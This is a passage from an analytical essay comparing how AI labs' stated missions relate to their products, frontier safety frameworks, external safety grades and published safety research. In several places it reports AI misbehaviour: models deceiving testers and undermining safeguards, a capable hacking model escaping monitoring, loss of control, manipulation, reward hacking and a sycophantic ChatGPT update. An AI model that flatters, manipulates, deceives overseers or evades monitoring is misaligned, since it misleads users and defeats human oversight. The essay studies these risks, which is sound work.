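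The promise of a personal AI for everyone explains why OpenAI put the assistant first, but not why it dropped video, since a tool that lets anyone make a film is as product-first as a tool that writes code. The shared design of the GPT models gave OpenAI a better technical reason to drop video, and businesses were spending money on coding.

At the same time, OpenAI was building a system that most of its customers would never use. This "automated research intern", planned for September 2026, was meant to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI considers this goal met. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. This figure measures effort, which can include a day spent on an experiment that fails, although Kahn describes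 it as more than three days of research output. A person still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

OpenAI's results that autumn also looked more like those of a science-first lab. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) included a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) described laboratory tests of proteins based on designs from GPT-6.2. The proteins showed evidence of binding to five targets, though specialised models had helped supply sequences and choose candidates.

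A purely product-first account wouldn't predict either result, since few ChatGPT users need a theorem about waves. OpenAI lists faster scientific progress among its goals, which could explain them. Brockman gave Kantrowitz a simpler explanation for strength in mathematics. He said labs have become very good at training models on tasks with a measurable result, and they started with mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. A lab that trains a model to write working code is therefore also likely to make it better at mathematics.

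The protein work is stronger evidence of a real interest in science than the proofs are. A proof needs only a capable model and a way to check it, while the protein work required someone to decide to make the proteins in a laboratory and pay for the tests. OpenAI may also have hoped to impress drug companies, which are potential customers. Still, someone who saw only OpenAI's proofs and Google's launch of Argon might well guess wrong about which lab had promised to put science first.

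### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's products seem far from its best-known promise. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Yet Anthropic's business has grown largely through coding. According to The Information, the big question for Google at its May 2026 developer conference was whether it could counter Anthropic's dominance in that field.

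The gap is smaller than it looks, because Amodei and Hassabis imagine different routes to a cure. AlphaFold helps a human biologist with one step of the research. Amodei wants an AI that can do everything a biologist does, including planning experiments and directing the people or robots that carry them out. A coding agent that can work on a large program for hours, test its changes and correct its mistakes is plausibly a step towards that. Anthropic has also begun to build more directly for science, launching Claude Science for biology and drug discovery in 2026 and hiring Jumper, Adler and Pritzel. But a company that cared only about revenue might also have started with coding and moved into drug discovery once it could afford to.

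A clearer conflict between money and principle arose over military work. OpenAI, xAI and Google all agreed to let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, as Nolan recounts, and the Pentagon responded by ordering the military to stop using Anthropic's products. Neither revenue nor the promise of medicines easily explains that refusal, so Anthropic's leaders probably acted on their fears. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter against their company's deal, but Google kept the deal, which suggests that employees' beliefs matter much less when executives don't share them.

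Meta is the least informative case because the same product would serve both its promise and its business. A social media company would want a personal assistant in its apps whether or not Zuckerberg believed in the promise. In October 2026, Meta introduced a model called Muse Wonder and advertised its results on agent tasks, as we would expect under either explanation. A better test would come if Meta found that its assistant earned more by keeping people in its apps than by helping them finish what they came to do.

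The gap between promise and product is widest at xAI, now SpaceXAI, which promises to understand the universe but sells a companion chatbot and a coding model. DeepMind's original two-step plan could be used to defend these products, along with almost any other product that improves the model or pays for the next one. DeepMind's plan at least produced AlphaFold within about ten years. Until SpaceXAI gives up some revenue for the sake of a scientific result, its promise explains very little about what it builds.

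### Choices that a promise explains

The labs followed their promises most clearly when doing so cost little or when nobody was forcing them to choose between those promises and other work. DeepMind built AlphaFold with Google's funding, before ChatGPT started a race between labs. OpenAI's protein tests probably cost little compared with training and running GPT-6. When a choice involved a large share of the computing power or the most valuable researchers, the labs usually favored the work their rivals were doing and their customers wanted. For example, Google moved a Nobel laureate from proteins to coding, and OpenAI dropped video.

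A promise can still matter a great deal under those conditions, since AlphaFold has helped millions of researchers and cost very little to train. But it doesn't determine what the largest models are for. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all now build general models that write code, use tools and do some science, and these models pose much the same dangers whatever the labs promised. The labs differ more in what they build around those models, such as DeepMind's specialised biology tools or SpaceXAI's companion. If a lab's promise makes it more attentive to some dangers and less attentive to others, the effect should be easiest to find there.

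## Which risks the labs' safety rules cover

The labs' largest models resemble one another, but the labs could still disagree about which dangers need a rule. A lab publishes these rules in a *frontier safety framework*, which lists the severe risks the lab tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. In Ocasio's terms, a framework is a channel through which the lab tests for and reports on every listed danger before a release.

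### From a risk to a required response

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical example. OpenAI chooses a risk domain, such as biological and chemical weapons, writes a threat model for it, and sets two thresholds. A model has "High" capability in this domain if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It has "Critical" capability if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process on its own.

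OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, since an attacker might find a way around the refusals. The biological tests cover five stages of an attack, from having the idea to releasing the weapon. Staff send the results to a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group, which can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies.

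The last part is the *required response*. A model with High capability needs strong safeguards before release. If a model has Critical capability, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, and must halt development until it has specified them. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can reject.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in its Astra model. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and estimated that this takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model on 3 September with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, according to its *Safety overview*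 (2026). OpenAI has no comparable threshold for models that make people dependent on them.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) works in much the same way but uses different names. "Early warning evaluations" show how close a model is to a "Critical Capability Level". If the model reaches one, staff must write a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model to the public. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains, for significant but less than severe harms.

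### What the five labs track

In the table below, Google DeepMind's column describes the April 2026 version of its safety rules. OpenAI's describes the April 2025 version, which the company plans to revise but was still using to judge Astra in September 2026. The columns for Anthropic, Meta and xAI describe the 2025 versions that Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic replaced its version in February 2026, and Meta and xAI have also updated theirs, so these three columns may not match the labs' current rules.

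| Risk | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic (2025) | Meta (2025) | xAI (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked | Under study, without a threshold | Tracked | Tracked |
| AI research automation | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Not tracked | Not tracked |
| Misalignment | Tracked through a model's ability to evade oversight | Mostly under research | Considered once AI can automate research | Not tracked | Tracked as loss of control |
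| Manipulation | Tracked, but exploratory | Dropped in April 2025 | Not tracked | Not tracked | Not tracked |
| User-level harm | Not tracked | Not tracked | Not tracked | Not tracked | Not tracked |

The first and last rows are the same for every lab. All five track biological and chemical weapons, whether they promise medicines or personal assistants, and none tracks harm to the people who use their products. The labs differ in the middle rows, but their promises don't predict those differences very well. Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, although its business depended on coding. Meta's rules didn't cover misalignment in 2025, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that they now include provisions on loss of control.

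The row on AI research automation fits OpenAI's promise better. OpenAI wants to build an automated researcher, and AI self-improvement is one of its three tracked dangers. A model reaches the company's High threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that none of the three new models had reached it. But Google DeepMind and Anthropic also track automated research, so OpenAI's concern may not come from its particular promise.

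Google DeepMind's threshold for biological risk is vaguer than OpenAI's, although one might expect a science-first lab to understand the dual-use problem best and so have the most careful rules. OpenAI says what kind of person its model would have to help and what that person could then make. A model reaches Google DeepMind's Critical level by giving "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale. The vaguer wording is weak evidence about what Google DeepMind's biologists know, since a lab may keep detailed threat models private. Also, the framework is about frontier models, while the products that set a science-first lab apart are narrow tools like AlphaFold.

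Misalignment is hard to place in a single category. OpenAI puts several related abilities, including deceiving testers and undermining safeguards, in "Research Categories", which it studies without a full set of thresholds and responses. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, points out that cybersecurity is the only tracked category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's reason is that a model that is good at hacking could break out of the systems the company uses to monitor it, which would make every other risk harder to control.

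### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI had tracked persuasion since the first version of its framework in December 2023. In April 2025 it removed the category and introduced five criteria that any tracked risk must meet:

1. The harm must be *plausible*, meaning OpenAI can identify a causal path to it.
2. It must be *measurable* with tests of what the model can do.
3. It must be *severe*, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
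4. It must be *net new*, so that nobody could have caused it in the same way, on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021.
5. It must be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that people feel the harm at once or nobody can feasibly put it right.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion didn't meet the criteria, and that many of the challenges it poses need solutions from society as a whole. Outside this framework, the company would still ban the use of its products for political manipulation, investigate influence operations and study how its models affect users' emotional well-being.

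OpenAI didn't explain which criteria persuasion failed, an omission that Stelling and colleagues criticize in its exclusions generally. The fifth criterion is the most likely obstacle, because propaganda usually works over months and other people can answer it in the meantime. The fourth may be another, because governments were running large influence campaigns long before chatbots existed.

These criteria would also exclude most user-level harm, even when it is large in total. Suppose a chatbot has 900 million users and contributes to grave injury for one in 300,000 of them. That would be 3,000 people, enough to count as severe. But the injuries would happen one at a time and have several causes, so a test before release would probably miss them. A lab could also argue that the harm was remediable because it could retrain the model after the first cases. That argument depends on the lab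 noticing those cases.

OpenAI acknowledges that its criteria draw partly on Meta's framework, and says that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Labs with different promises can end up with similar rules because they read one another's frameworks.

### Why Google DeepMind added manipulation

Five months later, Google DeepMind took the opposite approach, announcing a Critical Capability Level for *harmful manipulation* in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches this level if someone could misuse the model to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The change must come through people's interactions with the model, so the rule covers conversations, not mass-produced spam.

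Flynn and colleagues say the new level builds on the lab's research into how generative AI manipulates people and how to measure it. This is consistent with scientists studying a danger until they can test for it, and then writing a rule. But the lab is still unsure about this rule. It calls the level exploratory and recommends only moderate security for models that reach it, on the grounds that manipulation would cause harm more slowly than some other dangers and society could defend itself.

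Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* dates its first version to May 2024. For the next 11 months, OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk and Google DeepMind didn't. By the end of September 2025, Google DeepMind tracked it and OpenAI didn't. A simple version of the claim about promises fits only the first arrangement. OpenAI wants everyone to talk to a personal AI, so it has more reason than a lab devoted to scientific discovery to worry about what a persuasive AI could do to people. Neither lab changed its promise much between the two periods, so the promise can't explain both arrangements.

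The claim can be defended in two ways. First, Google DeepMind was also running the Gemini chatbot by then, so contact with users could have drawn its attention to manipulation. This keeps the link between users and evidence but gives up the idea that Google's scientific promise made the difference. Second, a product-first lab might treat persuasion as an everyday product problem and handle it outside the framework, as OpenAI said it would. But then both tracking persuasion and dropping it would count as signs of the same promise.

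Commercial incentives alone don't explain why OpenAI dropped its persuasion threshold while Google added one. A strict threshold could delay the release of any model that is good at conversation, and such models are much of what OpenAI sells. But Google sells a chatbot too, so its incentives were similar.

### How the law brought manipulation back

In May 2026, OpenAI added manipulation back to its published rules in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The company says it wrote the document to meet its legal obligations, and that the Preparedness Framework is still "the foundation" of its own approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

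Two sets of rules prompted the new document. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give regulators a safety framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear.

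The labs' lists are similar partly because of these laws. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the third draft of the European Code. The framework covers the same four risks that OpenAI now covers. OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes a model acting on its own in ways that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them. Those crimes come from California's law, so a company could arrive at them without any theory of benefit.

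Google DeepMind's change is also harder to interpret because the EU published the final Code in July 2025, two months before Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework. Flynn and colleagues credit their own research and don't mention the Code. They may have been planning the addition for a long time, or the Code may have settled a debate inside the company, and the published framework would look the same in either case.

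When the law requires labs to cover the same list of risks, their published rules can hide how each lab's promised benefit affects the risks it notices. Suppose Alder, the invented drug-discovery lab, worries about poisons, while Birch, the invented chatbot company, worries about lonely users. A law then requires both to publish rules on the same four risks. Their lists become identical, and someone who reads only the lists will conclude that the two companies notice the same risks. The law could also discourage companies from listing other risks they worry about. If Birch voluntarily adds a rule on emotional dependence, it might be fined for breaking that rule.

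How a lab treats a risk it is required to cover is therefore more informative than whether the risk is on its list. OpenAI's legal framework has three tiers of danger each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, which OpenAI calls "exploratory". The company argues that monitoring a model after release may work better against manipulation than testing it beforehand. Google DeepMind also calls its rule on manipulation exploratory, but it set a threshold to test for before release.

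That difference does fit the labs' promises. OpenAI believes in learning from deployment, and it prefers to look for manipulation while people are using the model. Hassabis wanted to understand systems in the laboratory first, and his lab tried to find a way to measure manipulation there. This evidence covers only one risk, and OpenAI's preference is also convenient for a company that wants to release models quickly. Still, the labs' promises may influence how they look for a danger more than whether they list it.

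### Where harm to users goes instead

Labs set out their rules on harm to users elsewhere. Google DeepMind leaves less severe risks to Google's wider AI Principles and safety practices. OpenAI has usage policies, separate work on young people, and a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. A policy agenda from OpenAI (2026) puts frontier model safety and youth safety under separate headings. OpenAI's *Safety* news page includes a community safety report, published in October 2026, with new protections for teenagers. Anthropic deals with harm to users in its usage policy and its published guidance on Claude's behaviour. Meta and xAI rely mainly on their product rules.

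This division is sensible because a lab can test a new model once for dangerous knowledge of viruses, but a chatbot's effect on a teenager depends on the teenager, the app and the length of their conversations. A team that works on the product all year may handle this better than a committee that meets before a launch. OpenAI also says it set a high threshold for severe harm so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

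The disadvantage is that the product teams' rules don't require the same reporting. OpenAI commits to publishing evaluation results for every tracked category when it makes a major release, so someone has to produce a result for biology and someone has to read it. After April 2025, the framework no longer required one for persuasion. Ten days after publishing the new version, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company soon withdrew it. None of the tracked categories was designed to detect excessive flattery.

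The legal definition of a catastrophe doesn't clearly cover harm spread across many users either. OpenAI's legal framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, a much lower threshold than its Preparedness Framework sets. But those losses must come from a single incident, so sixty people who were each harmed after months of separate conversations wouldn't clearly count.

### How the frameworks scored in December 2025

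A list of domains doesn't show how much a lab has promised to do about them. Stelling and colleagues, from the nonprofit SaferAI, tried to measure this for 12 companies. They turned risk management principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 criteria, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and deciding who is responsible.

Two researchers divided the first round of scoring between them, and two others checked the results for consistency. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 25% for limited information, 50% for moderate detail and 100% for an exemplary treatment. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "may consider". The team ignored the companies' research papers and other documents so that labs couldn't gain an advantage by publishing more.

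| Lab | Overall | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% |
| Median of all 12 companies | 18% | 16% |

The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. A company that adopted the best of the 12 companies' rules on each criterion would still score only 54% overall.

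OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored highest on the criterion for covering known risks, with 63% and 43%. OpenAI came first even though Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four domains that Stelling and colleagues suggested: weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research. OpenAI seems to have gained by splitting autonomy into several specific risks, so the score reflects how finely a company divides risks as well as how many it covers.

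Meta and xAI scored highest on describing how harm would happen, with 41% and 31%. Meta, for example, published a scenario in which AI carries out a complete attack on a well-protected company network. Neither lab is known for caution, and Meta scored well below Anthropic on responsibility and treatment, so a lab can evidently write a good threat model without having strong rules about what to do next.

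Stelling and colleagues looked for any commitment to search for kinds of danger that aren't already on the list, and every company scored 10% or less. This is the most important result for the causal chain. The theory of attention suggested that a theory of benefit matters most for dangers that nobody has told a lab to look for. If so, frameworks are a poor place to see its effect, because they mostly cover dangers that every lab has already heard about.

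The scores also don't measure whether companies keep their promises. xAI had promised to share evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which labs usually report them. A lab that is careful in private but has a short framework would score lower than its practices deserve. The ranking also depends on what an assessment measures. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this one, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

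Competition can weaken a lab's safety rules even for risks they still cover. OpenAI's rules allow it to lower its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the other company. Google DeepMind also considers other companies' models when judging how much risk a release would add. Stelling and colleagues warn that labs could lower their standards together this way. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had made different promises to pause unilaterally when a model approached a dangerous limit, and by mid-2026 all four had weakened or abandoned them.

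### A rough test with the July 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, grades companies on what they do as well as on their frameworks. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts reviewed evidence on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert gave a grade for each area and could decide how to weight the indicators. The institute then averaged the grades.

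Two of the areas allow a rough test of whether labs specialise. "Current harms" covers damage that AI systems are already doing, and "risk assessment" mostly covers tests for dangerous abilities. If labs' promises strongly influenced what they did, a product-first lab might do better on current harms and a science-first lab on risk assessment.

| Lab | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
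|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D- | D+ | C- |
| xAI | F | D- | D |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind matched each other's grades on both current harms and risk assessment, so these grades show no specialisation. Meta and xAI did worse on current harms than on risk assessment, although Meta promises everybody a personal assistant and xAI sells a companion chatbot. Labs that do well in one area also tend to do well in the others, which suggests that general effort on safety affects the grades more than interest in a particular risk.

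But the grades are a poor measure of how much attention a lab pays to current harms. Four of the nine indicators in this category are benchmarks, which test how safely a model responds to a fixed set of prompts. A lab with good engineers can do well on these without employing anyone who thinks about lonely users. Other indicators cover watermarks on AI-generated content, privacy and military use. None of the nine is specifically about emotional dependence, so a lab could study it for years with little effect on its grade.

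The closest measure is a new indicator of how companies respond to serious incidents, including deaths that families blame on chatbots. Even this would be hard to read as a measure of attention, because a lab with more users will have more incidents to answer for. Having more users could help a lab learn about harm to them, but it could also lower the lab's grade. OpenAI and Google DeepMind could both have earned a C for different reasons, one because it noticed many problems but fixed few, and the other because it noticed few.

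## Which risks the labs' published research studies

Frontier safety frameworks cover only a few dangers, and laws now require labs to include several of them. Researchers have more freedom to choose their topics, so labs' papers might show differences that their frameworks don't. If what a lab builds shapes which risks it notices, a product-first lab should publish more about harm to users than a science-first lab does, because it has more users to learn from.

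For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and Washington). They counted 1,178 of the papers as research on safety or reliability, and concluded that companies "severely neglect" risks that arise once people are using a product.

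Their figures support that conclusion for some risks. For others, including the way chatbots influence people's behaviour, companies look much like universities.

### Sorting 9,439 papers

The team found most of the papers by searching OpenAlex, a free research database, for terms such as "language model" and "GPT". OpenAlex leaves out papers that exist only on a company's website, so the team added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's sites, but not from Meta's. They say their sample probably understates the companies' influence.

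The safety papers were identified in two steps. A search for words such as "risk", "bias" and "testing" cut the sample by about half, dropping papers that contained none of them. An OpenAI language model then screened the remaining papers and rejected most of them as not really about safety or reliability. A model also sorted each safety paper into one of eight categories, such as alignment, privacy and security, or "post-deployment risks and model traits".

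Each paper could have only one category, and several papers on persuasion and *sycophancy* (a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear) went into alignment. The post-deployment category therefore understates how much research there was on these risks to users.

To get around this, Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for keywords, whether or not the model had classified them as safety research. The keywords for behavioural risks were variants of "sycophancy", "persuasion", "addictive" and "reward hacking" (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). For medicine, they were "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance".

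Finally, they divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper. This left 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers. About one in six of the company papers was on safety or reliability, compared with one in eight of the university papers.

### Companies and universities compared

Strauss and colleagues report that 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched any of their keywords for high-risk areas. Dividing their count for each area by the group's total gives a more detailed comparison:

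| Area | Company papers | Share of all company papers | University papers | Share of all university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical contexts | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Accuracy | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
| Behavioural risks | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |
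| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

If companies had written about each topic at the universities' rate, they would have produced about 23 papers on medicine instead of 9, and about 7 on behavioural risks instead of 6. Companies wrote about accuracy, which includes made-up facts and coding errors, at twice the universities' rate.

On these figures, companies gave behavioural risks very little attention, but no less than universities did. According to Strauss and colleagues, none of the 22 behavioural papers covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots, although families were already suing Character.AI over harm to teenagers.

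The result depends partly on which totals are used. The paper's tables also give 1,272 as the number of all company papers on generative AI, apparently because that row leaves out the 255 on safety. Using the smaller totals for both groups still gives shares of about 0.5% each. Compared with safety papers alone, behavioural papers come to 2.4% for companies (6 to 255) and 3.7% for universities (16 to 438). Companies would have needed only about three more behavioural papers to match the universities, so the difference is too small to support much of a conclusion.

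The keywords are a bigger problem because they can miss papers about harm to users. A paper about a model that cheats on a programming test counts as behavioural if its abstract mentions reward hacking, but one about lonely people and companion chatbots might not match any of the terms. The medical keywords would match a paper on a tool for summarising hospital records and could miss one on a chatbot that gives bad advice to someone at home. Only 26% of the medical papers in the two groups counted as safety research. Universities may have written more medical papers simply because several have medical schools whose staff want to use AI.

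The comparison also changes when measured by citations. The large gap in medicine almost disappears, with medical papers receiving 1.0% of the companies' citations and 1.1% of the universities'. Behavioural papers received about 0.5% of the companies' citations and 0.3% of the universities'. Misinformation is the clearest case of companies doing less, with 0.5% of their citations and 1.8% of the universities'.

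Some of the publicity for the study overstated its main result. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary by the same team, says that 96% of companies' "safety" outputs stop at concerns that arise before deployment. But the remaining 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. A rough correction is to assume that company papers in each area were as likely to count as safety research as the area's papers in general. On that assumption, about 32 of the companies' 255 safety papers covered the high-risk areas, or 12%, which is still small but three times the published share.

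### The missing breakdown by lab

The table combines all five companies, so it can't show whether OpenAI and Google DeepMind studied different risks. Google accounts for 969 of the 1,527 company papers, including some by researchers outside DeepMind. Microsoft has 369, Meta and OpenAI have 64 each, and Anthropic has 62. The company column therefore mostly describes Google and Microsoft. The table would be the same whether OpenAI had written all six behavioural papers, which would be 9% of its research, or Google had written them all and OpenAI none.

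The appendix doesn't break down the risk areas by lab, but it discusses six papers on sycophancy, persuasion and deception by name. All three papers on sycophancy are from Anthropic. Even if Anthropic got only half the credit for each because of outside co-authors, they would make up 2.4% of its output, about six times the share for behavioural papers across all the companies.

These few examples suggest a real difference between labs, but they aren't a full count. The causal chain doesn't explain this difference well. The first of the three papers came out in December 2022, before Anthropic had released a chatbot to the public, so complaints from a mass audience can't have prompted it.

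The papers give researchers worried that a future AI will deceive its makers a good reason to study why today's chatbots flatter their users. One paper treats sycophancy as a mild example of a model exploiting a badly chosen goal. Another found that models trained on people's ratings tend to favour agreeable, well-written answers over better ones, probably because the raters do too. DeepMind also published a broad survey of language models' risks to users and society before it had a public chatbot.

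### Testing the explanation from money and existential risk

Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives shape the companies' research by discouraging them from publicising faults in their own products. They argue that a concern with *existential risk*, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, also shapes the research. It leads researchers to treat the model itself as the source of danger, they argue, and to study its goals and abilities more than its effects on the people using it.

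Commercial incentives could explain some of the differences between companies' and universities' research. Companies study accuracy more than universities do, which fits because accuracy makes a product easier to sell. They study misinformation less, and such research can embarrass a company without improving its products. But by the same reasoning, we would expect companies to avoid copyright, over which they faced nearly 30 lawsuits, and auditing, which could expose their faults. They devote about the same share of their papers to each of these areas as universities do, although the copyright comparison rests on only five papers.

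Incentives explain the neglect of behavioural risks less well. Universities don't sell chatbots, so if fear of bad publicity were the main reason for the neglect, universities should have studied these risks much more. Strauss and colleagues say that concern with existential risk also spread to universities, through centres at Berkeley and Stanford. That could explain why both labs and universities neglected behavioural risks, but it also means there is no unaffected group to compare them with. The Anthropic papers also suggest that worrying about misalignment can lead researchers to study a harm to users.

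Another part of their argument supports a stronger reply. Companies have records of how millions of people use their products, while a university team that wants to study emotional dependence usually has to recruit volunteers. Because the research is easier for companies, they should have published more of it if both groups cared equally. Equal shares could therefore reflect a lack of interest at companies as well as a lack of data at universities.

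The data can't settle whether a lack of access to AI product data has held back universities' research on behavioural risks, but a policy that Strauss and colleagues propose could help. It would give verified academics limited samples of this data, accredited auditors more, and regulators the most. If lack of access has been holding universities back, their research on these risks should increase once they have the samples. If it doesn't, the explanation probably has more to do with what researchers find interesting or can get funded.

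The sample ends in March 2025. The peer-reviewed version, *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (2026), covers the same papers and dates, so it doesn't show whether later lawsuits and incidents changed what companies study.

### The 80 papers on large-scale risks

An earlier count, ending in July 2024, has a little more detail on individual labs. To analyze incentives, Delaney and colleagues sorted their 80 papers from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI into 11 kinds of research.

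Most of the papers fell into four of the eleven categories. There were 31 on improving how models learn from human feedback, 19 on mechanistic interpretability, 10 on *robustness* (keeping a model reliable on unusual or hostile inputs), and 9 on testing for dangerous abilities. The other seven categories had 11 papers between them, with none on safety between interacting AI systems or on methods for controlling untrusted AI.

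Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 interpretability papers, though they give the total as 17 in one place and 19 in another. They also mention two recent DeepMind papers on *unlearning*, which removes dangerous knowledge, such as how to design a biological weapon, from a trained model. These two papers are weak evidence that DeepMind's knowledge of biology led it to study this risk, because unlearning began as a way to protect people's privacy and so few papers could reflect the interests of one small team.

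The method also missed some of DeepMind's work. Delaney and colleagues counted a paper if the company's website linked to it, or if its first author worked there and its title contained certain keywords. These criteria excluded the work of DeepMind's team on game theory and interacting AI systems, and DeepMind's published tests of how well such systems cooperate.

Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, found a similar gap in his own field. In a comment on Stein-Perlman (2024, *IAPS*), a post about the count, he listed three interpretability papers from his lab that the count had missed, two more that would fit a broader definition, and two blog posts. Adding the five papers would reduce Anthropic's share of the category from 63% to 50%. One of the researchers replied that the papers fell outside both search methods and that the team had let each company decide what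 to call a paper. The count therefore included Anthropic's short research updates, which its website listed as papers, but not DeepMind's comparable blog posts.

The total was also sensitive to an error in the study's code. The first version of the study by Delaney and colleagues reported 61 papers, and correcting the error raised this to 80, an increase of almost a third.

None of these corrections would help with the main question about users, because the study covers only large-scale dangers.

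### Counts from 2026

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind. A version of Google's Gemini estimated from the titles alone whether each item was about safety, AI capabilities or something else.

OpenAI's share of safety research was rising, and DeepMind's seemed to be rising slightly. Anthropic's was falling steadily, which surprised the analyst, since Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. The analyst suggests that Anthropic's product teams may have begun to publish more.

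Anthropic also publishes many of its safety findings only on a separate alignment website, which the count didn't include. So its share of safety research could have appeared to fall because researchers posted their work there instead.

DeepMind's share has a different problem, which is that it depends on how much other research the lab publishes. Suppose two labs each publish 20 safety papers. One also publishes 5 papers on language models and keeps the rest of that work secret, so safety makes up 80% of its output. The other also publishes 60 papers on biology and materials, which its competitors can't use to build a better chatbot, so safety makes up 25%. The science-first lab looks much less interested in safety, even though it does as much safety research. The January analysis also doesn't classify safety papers by risk, so it can't show whether the labs worry about different things.

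Counting conference papers is one way to compare the labs' safety research. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model that read their titles and abstracts classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety papers. The share grew from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Google DeepMind researchers wrote or co-wrote 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI researchers 74 and Anthropic researchers 51.

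This order is almost the reverse of the labs' reputations for safety, partly because DeepMind is large and its researchers often write for conferences, while Anthropic prefers to publish on its own websites. The ranking therefore depends on where researchers publish as well as on how much safety research they do.

The paper counts also show that labs can take a risk seriously while publishing few conference papers on it. Biological risk had 3 papers, compared with 657 on interpretability and 457 on training models to follow human intentions. Yet all five labs' safety frameworks track biological weapons, which are among the dangers that labs take most seriously. Much of the work on them appears in the reports that accompany new models, or stays private because the details could help an attacker. Some may also be counted in the 55 papers on testing for dangerous abilities.

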